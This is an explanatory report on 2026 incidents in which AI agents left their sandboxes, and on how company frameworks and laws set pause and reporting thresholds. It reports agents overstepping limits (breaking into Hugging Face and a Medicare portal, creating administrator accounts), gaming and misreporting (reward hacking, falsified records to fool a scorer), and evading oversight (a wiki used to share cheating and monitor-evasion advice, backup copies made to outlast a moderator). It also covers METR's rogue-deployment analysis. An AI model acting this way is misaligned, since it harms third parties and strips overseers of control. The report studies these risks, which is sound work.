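| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, skipping the outside review stage, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says that human checking is the main bottleneck.

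VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and calls the results "a staggering failure." It counted only the public ledger entries marked as fixed and compared them with all 37,966 candidates, most of which Anthropic had not reported to anyone. VulnCheck also takes about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's model.

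VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. The outside firms had judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. It is therefore a better measure of whether the models' findings are real than of whether they are new or important.

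The backlog also creates a group of flaws that don't fit the usual categories well. Maintainers know about roughly 4,500 reported findings that they haven't patched. These are no longer zero-days if the term means flaws that maintainers don't know about, but operators still have no patch to install, and another agent could find the same flaws independently.

### What a new flaw costs

Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious being a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of the full search, several hundred dollars per finding, is a fairer measure. A similar search of the video software FFmpeg cost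 about $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that 16 years of testing had missed.

By November, OpenAI had reported a cost for flaws that its system had exploited as well as found. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which the system found, validated and wrote patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws. The API cost was $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Each flaw lets an attacker with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The system identified 1,724 flaws in all, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), and exploited 55 per cent of them. It also used at least ten exploitation techniques that nobody had described before.

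Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the 948 flaws. Excluding that third raises the cost per flaw to about $1,900. This figure leaves out staff time and the cost of developing the model.

Human researchers charge far more, at least in public competitions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $27,600 each. The twentyfold gap is only a rough indication, because prizes aren't the same as costs and the contest has different targets. Still, many people who could never have found a kernel flaw themselves can afford $1,280.

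### Does a zero-day still mark exceptional ability?

In early 2026, a working zero-day exploit by an agent was reasonable evidence of unusual skill. Opus 4.6 could find new flaws but rarely exploit them, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of it. By the end of the year, finding a new flaw in a much-studied program still required a capable model, but not one that stood out from its competitors.

As ordinary agents improve, exploiting a new flaw becomes weaker evidence that an agent is one of the best. Suppose the best agents would find and use a new flaw in 40 per cent of runs in some environment, and ordinary agents in 1 per cent. An observer who sees it happen should multiply the odds that the agent is one of the best by 40. If ordinary agents improve until they succeed in 20 per cent of runs, the same observation only doubles the odds. The exploit is still just as damaging, and it still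 proves that the agent can find and use new flaws.

The number of attempts also matters, because agents that rarely find a usable flaw are still likely to find one if their operator launches enough of them. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running before the Hugging Face attack, so the zero-days those agents found are strong evidence of what a group that large can do with that much computing, but weaker evidence of what a single agent can do. A success rate or a cost per flaw would be more informative than knowing only that an agent found one.

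No study has rated known and new weaknesses on a common scale of difficulty, but the results for the two overlap a great deal. Among known weaknesses, the best models of late 2025 completed some container escapes easily and could not complete others. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded with 21 per cent of the supplied flaws in ordinary programs and 6 per cent of those in the Linux kernel. Six months later, OpenAI's system found and exploited hundreds of kernel flaws of its own choosing. New flaws vary just as widely, from crashes useless to an attacker to the ten cases in which Mythos Preview took complete control.

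Difficulty therefore seems to vary at least as much among known flaws, and among new ones, as it does between the two groups. New flaws probably take more work on average, as they did on Dinaburg's computer. But an investigator judging how impressive an exploit is would learn more from how thoroughly people had already searched the program, which defences were on, and how many attempts the agents made.

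## Should the thresholds that trigger pauses, safeguards and reports depend on the route?

Developers and governments base their risk thresholds on capability, conduct or harm. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do if it tries, such as writing exploits without help. A conduct threshold depends on what a model did without permission. A harm threshold depends on what resulted, such as stolen records, lost money or injuries. The route an agent took out of its sandbox is good evidence of capability, weaker evidence about conduct and almost no evidence of harm. Of the rules in use in late 2026, the company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds and the reporting laws mostly use harm thresholds.

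### Where zero-days appear in company frameworks

OpenAI gives novelty the most weight. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High hacking ability if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A published flaw can be operationally relevant, so a model could reach High without finding anything new. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many important, well-defended systems in real use, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal.

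OpenAI also mentioned zero-days in a later explanation of High. A model would qualify if it could break into well-defended systems remotely with working zero-day exploits. It would also qualify if it gave meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, which still doesn't require a new flaw.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses one internally on a large scale. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which is a less demanding condition than having them in place. OpenAI says it is concerned with novelty because new kinds of attack are "unpredictable and scarce". They are still unpredictable, but they were much less scarce by November 2026, when OpenAI's own system had exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

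One zero-day is not enough to make a model Critical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found at least four unknown flaws in Artifactory, yet OpenAI did not put either of their models in that category. That decision fits the wording of the threshold, which requires many critical systems, because Artifactory is one product. The first model designated Critical was Astra, which had no part in the attack, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. OpenAI based that designation on evaluations and expert assessments. It had said only that it could not rule out Critical ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August.

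OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. It has three tiers of hacking ability, from help with known attack methods to "autonomous discovery and exploitation of unknown vulnerabilities". Its separate tiers for loss of control are based on autonomy, deception and the ability to evade monitoring, not on whether an exploit is new. OpenAI describes most of these loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

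Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The 2024 and 2025 versions treated hacking as something to investigate and set no formal threshold for it. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request outside review of those reports since April. The people who write and review a risk report can consider an incident whether it arose from an operator's mistake or a new vulnerability.

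The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold by how much a model would add to the harm from high-impact attacks. A model could reach that threshold by exploiting only published vulnerabilities.

### Automatic stops

Since August both OpenAI and Anthropic have added rules that require a response to conduct within minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under this rule, the responders who let the June run continue would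 have had to stop it.

The rule is expensive, as OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers. In November the company went further. It now trains models in environments without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model online, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research systems must also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

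Anthropic built a classifier that checks its tests for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the environment and for cases where a model "unexpectedly obtains internet access". In either case the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent that finds a connection somebody forgot to close therefore gets the same response as one that tries to force its way out.

### What developers must report by law

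California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most qualifying events involve severe harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defines as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The $100 million that Hugging Face has demanded from OpenAI is a tenth of that financial threshold.

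One of the Californian triggers does concern conduct. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that used an open path and then hid what it had done would come closer to this trigger than one that used a zero-day and hid nothing.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions but allows 72 hours for a report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

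In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The most severe incidents have a two-day deadline, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. None of these categories depends on whether the weakness was new.

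The two invented freight-company incidents are a convenient test of these rules. Both involve the same theft of records, through an open connection in one case and a zero-day in the other. The table assumes that the developers' rules also cover the contractor's machines.

| Rule | What sets it off | Open path | Zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies against hardened targets | No | Not by itself |
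| OpenAI's High level | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's classifier | An escape attempt or unexpected internet access | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | No | No |
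| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm | Arguable | Equally arguable |

Only the capability rules clearly distinguish between the two incidents. The reporting rules have a different weakness, because they might not require a developer to report either one.

### A German wiki and a Medicare portal

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents started using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board. They posted answers to their tasks, along with advice on how to cheat and how to hide their behaviour from monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

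Anyone can edit the wiki, as on Wikipedia, so the agents had no access controls to bypass. They didn't need to escape from a sandbox either, because OpenAI had authorised them to use the web, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. In the terms used earlier, they used a permitted service in an unintended way. Researchers later traced related activity to other sites, where agents had picked up access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query a public FBI database of crime statistics. The keys were leaked credentials, and again the agents didn't need to discover a flaw.

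The agents' response when someone tried to stop them is more worrying than how they got in. In Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The activity dropped to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July. Nightingale found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site before the agents stopped, and inferred that staff had discovered the activity and shut it down.

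OpenAI told the public nothing about this until Reuters reported it in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's explanation that the incident was misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI contrasted it with the attack on Hugging Face, which had affected the security of OpenAI and others. OpenAI had handled that attack as a traditional security incident and disclosed its role the next day.

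OpenAI distinguished between security incidents and research findings, so the novelty of a flaw was not its stated criterion. In practice, though, cases where an agent doesn't need to break into anything will usually be classed as research findings. "Similar to the ones we'd shared" is also a poor reason for not reporting a case, because people outside the company can't tell how common a behaviour is if they only hear about the first few examples.

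The European code might not have required a report about the wiki. The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The Commission nevertheless confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but didn't say when it arrived. In the United States, Tyler Johnston, head of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

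In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal on 18 June and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. That points to a flaw in the portal rather than a stolen login, but it isn't clear whether anyone already knew about the flaw.

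Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox. It had taken roughly eight weeks to notice the break-in and nearly four more to tell anyone in the government. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

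Knowing whether the flaw was new would have helped the portal's engineers, but they needed to secure the server either way, so there was no reason to wait for that information. A duty to report to a regulator doesn't by itself ensure that the organisation the agent broke into, which most needs to know, is told. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure process, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. The first six reports included agents that searched for exposed keys, uploaded files to public sites against instructions, and wrote jailbreak-like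 instructions into summaries of their own work. As Fried and Sabin describe them, none involved a newly discovered flaw.

This is a conduct threshold, and it would probably have covered the wiki. It would have been less useful in the Medicare case, because complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track. Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline for that track, although OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete. The victims of a break-in could therefore wait longer for an account of it than the public would wait to learn that an agent had cheated on a spreadsheet.

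### What the companies paused

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it paused or reversed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model showed signs of gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month | Faulty tasks, and accidental training on models' written reasoning |
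| July | OpenAI | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| July to August | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its own incidents |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
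| By 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold | The attack and the findings on Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Several of these problems arose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

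The route seems to have made little difference to how the companies first responded. OpenAI's agents had used zero-days and Anthropic's had used a connection left open by mistake, but both companies stopped risky work until they had better isolation and monitoring. Only the pause of 7 August was based solely on a capability threshold. In that pause, OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and let other Astra work continue.

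Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. The delay is a useful precedent because a developer that slows down only after an incident acts after its agents have already broken into something. But it was entirely at Anthropic's discretion, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to predict or enforce another.

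OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. Most of the current version dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), when the main question was whether a model was safe to release. The 2026 incidents happened in training and testing, often with models that the public couldn't use.

### Reasons to respond more strongly to a zero-day

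One argument for a longer pause after a zero-day is that the operator can't know when the repair is complete. An agent that has found one unknown flaw may well find others, even in a correctly configured sandbox. A contractor that left a connection open can close it in a day and check that it stays closed, but nobody can run an equivalent check for undiscovered flaws. OpenAI's July repair kept its agents off the internet for only about a day after tests resumed.

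Requiring a pause and a report to a regulator for every wrong setting could also be impractical. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. If each had triggered a pause and a report, Anthropic's researchers would have stopped and started constantly, and the regulator would have had trouble picking out the serious cases. The trigger should be whether the agent reached anyone else's systems, rather than whether the vulnerability was new. That rule would exclude these minor cases and still cover an agent that broke into a company through an open connection.

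### Rewarding the leakier sandbox

Suppose two laboratories each run the same agent 1,000 times, and in 50 of those runs it tries to escape. The first laboratory has left an internet connection open, so all 50 attempts succeed. The second has sealed its sandbox properly, so 48 attempts fail and two succeed through a zero-day. If only new exploits trigger a pause, the second laboratory has to pause after two escapes, while the first can continue after 50. Because the open connection made an exploit unnecessary, the first can also truthfully say that its agent has never defeated a sandbox.

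Dinaburg's agent turned to new flaws only after he removed the easier options, so an operator who leaves those options in place may never find out what its agent can do. A rule that discounts misconfigurations would be most lenient towards operators with the weakest isolation.

Such a rule would also miss most of the troubling conduct of 2026. Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and the agents on the German wiki worked around a moderator who was deleting their posts, both without finding a new flaw. The operator can fix a wrong setting in a day, but the fix doesn't make the model any less ready to act this way.

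Staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether to stop a run can't wait to learn whether a flaw was new. JFrog announced its fixes a month after agents first used Artifactory's token flaw, long after a five-day reporting deadline would have expired. Novelty is therefore impractical as a trigger for urgent action, though it can inform decisions that take weeks, such as how to classify a model.

### Letting novelty count towards capability only

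Under a sensible compromise, the novelty of an exploit would affect only capability thresholds. Conduct thresholds would depend on what the agent had permission to do, what evidence it had that it was out of scope, and how far it went. Harm thresholds would depend on the damage. In both freight-company incidents, the contractor would stop the run and promptly notify the company. Only the zero-day would count as new evidence of the agent's hacking ability and prompt the developer to reassess it.

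This rule needs two qualifications. A new exploit can justify raising an estimate of an agent's capability, but the absence of one should not lower it, since an agent with an open path has no reason to look for a flaw. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats what a model achieves in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what it may do later.

The other qualification is that a high capability rating shouldn't require novelty. An agent that could exploit every published flaw on thousands of unpatched machines within hours of its announcement would be extremely dangerous, even if it never discovered a flaw itself. The High level in the *Preparedness Framework* allows for this, but the Critical level does so less clearly, because one of its definitions requires new exploits and the other requires a new strategy.

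Conduct thresholds also have weaknesses. The instructions determine what is out of scope, so an operator could avoid violations by writing vague instructions. The prompts in Anthropic's first three incidents set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. A rule could close this gap by treating every outside organisation's live systems as off limits unless that organisation has agreed to the test.

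Detection is harder to fix. The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist in Constantin, it had underestimated what the model could do. The OpenAI agent's visit to the Medicare portal went unnoticed for about eight weeks. A reporting duty would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor.

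OpenAI and Anthropic drew similar lessons from different kinds of incident. After the zero-days, OpenAI redesigned its controls so that a single compromised program would not be enough to give an agent internet access. After the open connection, Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence and needed several. Independent layers help against both wrong settings and unknown flaws, so operators should have them in place before restarting after either kind of incident. After a zero-day, they should also keep the vulnerable program out of agents' reach until its maker has fixed it.

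## What does each kind of incident say about the chance of losing control?

Rules about pauses and reports respond to what agents have already done, while forecasters are asking about loss of control, which hasn't happened yet. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. In every incident described so far, somebody stopped the agents or their runs ended, but each incident is still evidence about how often agents get out of the places they are meant to stay in. A simple model shows why an open path and a zero-day are evidence about different parts of the risk of losing control.

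### The chance of escape in one run

Four quantities determine how likely an agent is to escape in a single run:

- *a* is the chance that the agent tries to get out.
- *o* is the chance that the operator has left a path open.
- *f* is the chance that an agent that tries will find an open path.
- *c* is the chance that an agent that tries will make a path where none was open, for example with a zero-day.

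The chance of escape is then *a* × [*o* × *f* + (1 − *o*) × *c*].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents try to get out in 10 per cent of runs and operators leave a path open in 1 per cent. Agents that look for an open path find it 90 per cent of the time, and when no path is open, 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed. The chance of escape in a given run is then 0.1 × [0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001], or about 1 in 1,000, and open paths account for nine-tenths of it. An operator that left paths open half as often would cut the risk by 45 per cent.

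If agents get much better at finding flaws, so that *c* rises to 0.1, the chance of escape goes up to about 1 in 93, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from exploits. Halving *o* then cuts the risk by only about 4 per cent. An operator that never left a path open would still face a risk of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 when *c* was low. Halving *a* halves the risk in both cases.

| Kind of incident | What a forecaster can learn | What remains unknown |
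|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves by an open path | The operator sometimes leaves paths open (*o*), and agents find them (*f*) | Whether the agent could have forced a way out (*c*), or would have tried |
| An agent is refused access, then gets out with a zero-day | Agents can make a path (*c* is above zero), and some try even after a refusal (*a*) | How many attempts failed, and how often the operator leaves paths open |
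| An agent attacks outsiders from a connection it was allowed to use | How the agent behaves once it is online | All four quantities, since the agent had nothing to escape from |

The quantities may also affect one another. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Closing one path could therefore make an agent more likely to look for another. If closing every path raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.15 while *c* was 0.1, the risk would rise from 1 in 93 to 1 in 67. Nobody has measured an effect of this size, but the possibility gives developers who seal a sandbox a good reason to let the agent abandon its task. Training for persistence probably raises both *a* and *c*.

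Another weakness of the model is that an agent can use an open connection without meaning to escape. A more careful version would have separate values of *a* for leaving unintentionally and for forcing a way out.

An exploit can also make other agents more likely to break their bounds. The first agent has to discover the flaw, but once it shares the method, the next agent can use it without discovering anything. In July, OpenAI's agents had a message board for sharing such methods.

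### What the published counts can estimate

The incident reports contain several figures that look like rates of misbehaviour.

| Count | Rate | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 141,006 Anthropic runs | 1 in 23,500 | Hacking tests in which Anthropic thought a model could have got online |
| 7 of about 481 million Anthropic records | 1 in 69 million | A much wider search, including work unrelated to hacking |
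| 10 of 122 AISI runs | 8% | One hacking challenge, with internet access allowed |
| 9 of 43 AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 21% | The same challenge, one model |

The rate of 1 in 23,500 doesn't measure how likely a Claude model is to break into a stranger's computer when it easily could, because the total includes runs with no open path to one. If 600 of the runs had such a path, models attacked outsiders in 1 per cent of them, but if only 60 did, the figure is 10 per cent. The published count is consistent with either figure.

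In the wider search, Anthropic scanned the 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The number of known runs rose only from six to seven, but the rate fell almost 3,000-fold because the total included many more harmless records. Either rate could help Anthropic predict how many incidents would occur if it repeated the same mix of work with the same models and settings, but neither would help another laboratory much.

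AISI's figures are closer to a propensity because every agent had internet access, but they are imprecise. If the runs were independent, Mythos 5's incidents in nine of 43 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no such incidents in 44 runs, which is compatible with an average rate of up to about 7 per cent.

However, the runs weren't independent. AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a sustained effort by one agent.

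The same problem affects the July attack on a larger scale, because one agent started the message board that roughly 1,200 agents used. When Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. They also found that agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, but it never became popular. A forecaster can therefore count at least two inventions of a message board that day, but shouldn't assume that the 1,200 agents made 1,200 separate decisions.

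Runs can also share a setting. With the first set of invented values, 1,000 runs give one escape on average. If each run has its own 1 per cent chance of an open path, the chance of at least one escape is 63 per cent. If all the runs share one setting, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, but around 90 agents escape when the path is open. Anthropic's seven runs look more like the shared case, since they all took place in exercises built by one contractor. A long period without escapes is therefore weak evidence that an operator's settings are sound.

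### Missed incidents and later repairs

All these counts include only incidents that someone noticed. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents it now knows about, and its second found all four and nothing else as serious. If the two searches tended to make different mistakes, this would suggest that few incidents that serious remain undiscovered. But both searches relied on AI models to read the records, and Mythos 5's insistence that its surroundings were simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors. METR similarly warns that its catalogue of incidents could be missing much more severe ones that companies failed to report or catch.

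Known incidents may also understate how often agents leave by open paths compared with exploits. An agent that uses an open connection doesn't have to get past a barrier, so it may not set off an alarm. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were so active inside Artifactory that they crashed it. However, a skilful exploit can also go unnoticed.

Repairs make the old counts less useful for predicting future incidents. Anthropic's contractor no longer has the same open connection, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the internal model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. Correcting a setting lowers *o*, but perhaps only temporarily, because OpenAI warns that gaps often reappear through human error or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Patching a flaw lowers *c* only to the extent that agents can't find another, and they are getting better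 at finding them. A forecaster should therefore estimate the quantities again for each new model and environment.

### From hacking tests to ordinary use

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from training and testing, where agents had fewer safeguards than the models customers use. After the July attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from OpenAI's commercial products, instead of the generic instructions it uses to test research models, could cut that rate more than 100-fold.

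This is the best evidence that the July behaviour depended on the setting. In the model, a hundredfold drop would reduce *a* from 0.1 to 0.001, and with *c* at 0.1 the chance of escape would fall from 1 in 93 to about 1 in 9,300. But OpenAI says only that the rate "can" drop this far, so the figure may be nearer to a best case than an average. The remaining rate also depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold drop leaves 1 run in 200 if the rate starts at 50 per cent, and 1 in 10,000 if it starts at 1 per cent.

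Customers also start many more runs than testers do. If the risk per run is 100 times lower but there are 1,000 times as many runs, the expected number of escapes is ten times higher. But few customers ask an agent to hack anything, and even fewer ask it to do so by a route that can't work.

Commercial models have other protections. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of them. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

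METR believes that most of the incidents of overreach it catalogued from public documents occurred during real use. Routine monitoring could have caught all of them, so they are better evidence that agents exceed their instructions than that agents can do so undetected.

The production result is least relevant to agents working inside AI companies, the ones that worry forecasters most. These companies use their newest models internally, and OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack the safeguards in its products. A low rate among customers' agents therefore wouldn't show that internal agents are equally restrained.

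### What an agent needs after it escapes

Breaking into a company isn't enough to put an agent beyond human control. The agent would also need access that still works after the first repair, resources such as computing power and money, a way to evade correction, and a reason to continue.

OpenAI's agents made the most progress toward lasting access. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. A signing key stolen on 13 July still worked for other agents six days later. At Hugging Face, agents set up a channel for sending commands to the servers they had taken over, but Hugging Face had cut them off by 13 July, two days after the break-in began.

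The agents were much weaker on resources. They used other people's accounts and servers, but OpenAI was still running the models and could stop them by ending their runs. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, but only to pay for a phone number.

The evidence on whether agents evade correction is mixed. The agents on the German wiki worked around a moderator for days. In July OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records, mainly to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to thwart human reviewers, and it says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. This claim is hard to reconcile with the falsified output that Wijk and colleagues found, unless OpenAI means different records. A method developed to fool a scorer could also fool a person reading the same transcript.

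Anthropic found that its models' only reason to continue was to solve the exercises they had been given. One of the four repeatedly tried to quit, and another stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real company. OpenAI's agents were also trying to pass their tests, but some risked failing their own task to help the group, so their aims already went somewhat beyond the assignment.

People's ability to respond matters as much as the agent's abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the Hugging Face attack as an "indication", its term for documented evidence of a concerning pattern. After running exercises in 2025 in which participants rehearsed a loss of control at an AI laboratory, IST concluded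 that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. OpenAI's decision to let its June run continue after an alert supports that conclusion.

No one has measured the probability of any of these conditions, and the overall estimate depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose an escape has a chance of 1 in 93, and each of the four further conditions has a 10 per cent chance once the earlier ones have been met. All five then occur in about 1 run in 930,000. If each further condition has a 50 per cent chance instead, all five occur in about 1 run in 1,500. The higher values aren't absurd, because an agent skilled and persistent enough to meet one condition is more likely to meet the others.

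### Could agents start a rogue deployment?

An agent might not have to leave the company's computers for the company to lose control of it. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which could happen inside a developer's own data centre. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them.

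METR organised its analysis around capabilities, alignment and monitoring. The 80,000 Hours podcast discussion *Landmark new METR report* recasts these as means, motive and opportunity. Means roughly matches the model's *c* and *f*, motive its *a*, and opportunity its *o*, except that the podcast's opportunity also includes weak monitoring.

METR assessed agents' means by combining benchmark results with eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

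To judge agents' motives, METR relied more on real incidents than on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but those monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would have great difficulty doing the same, because they need to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

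METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

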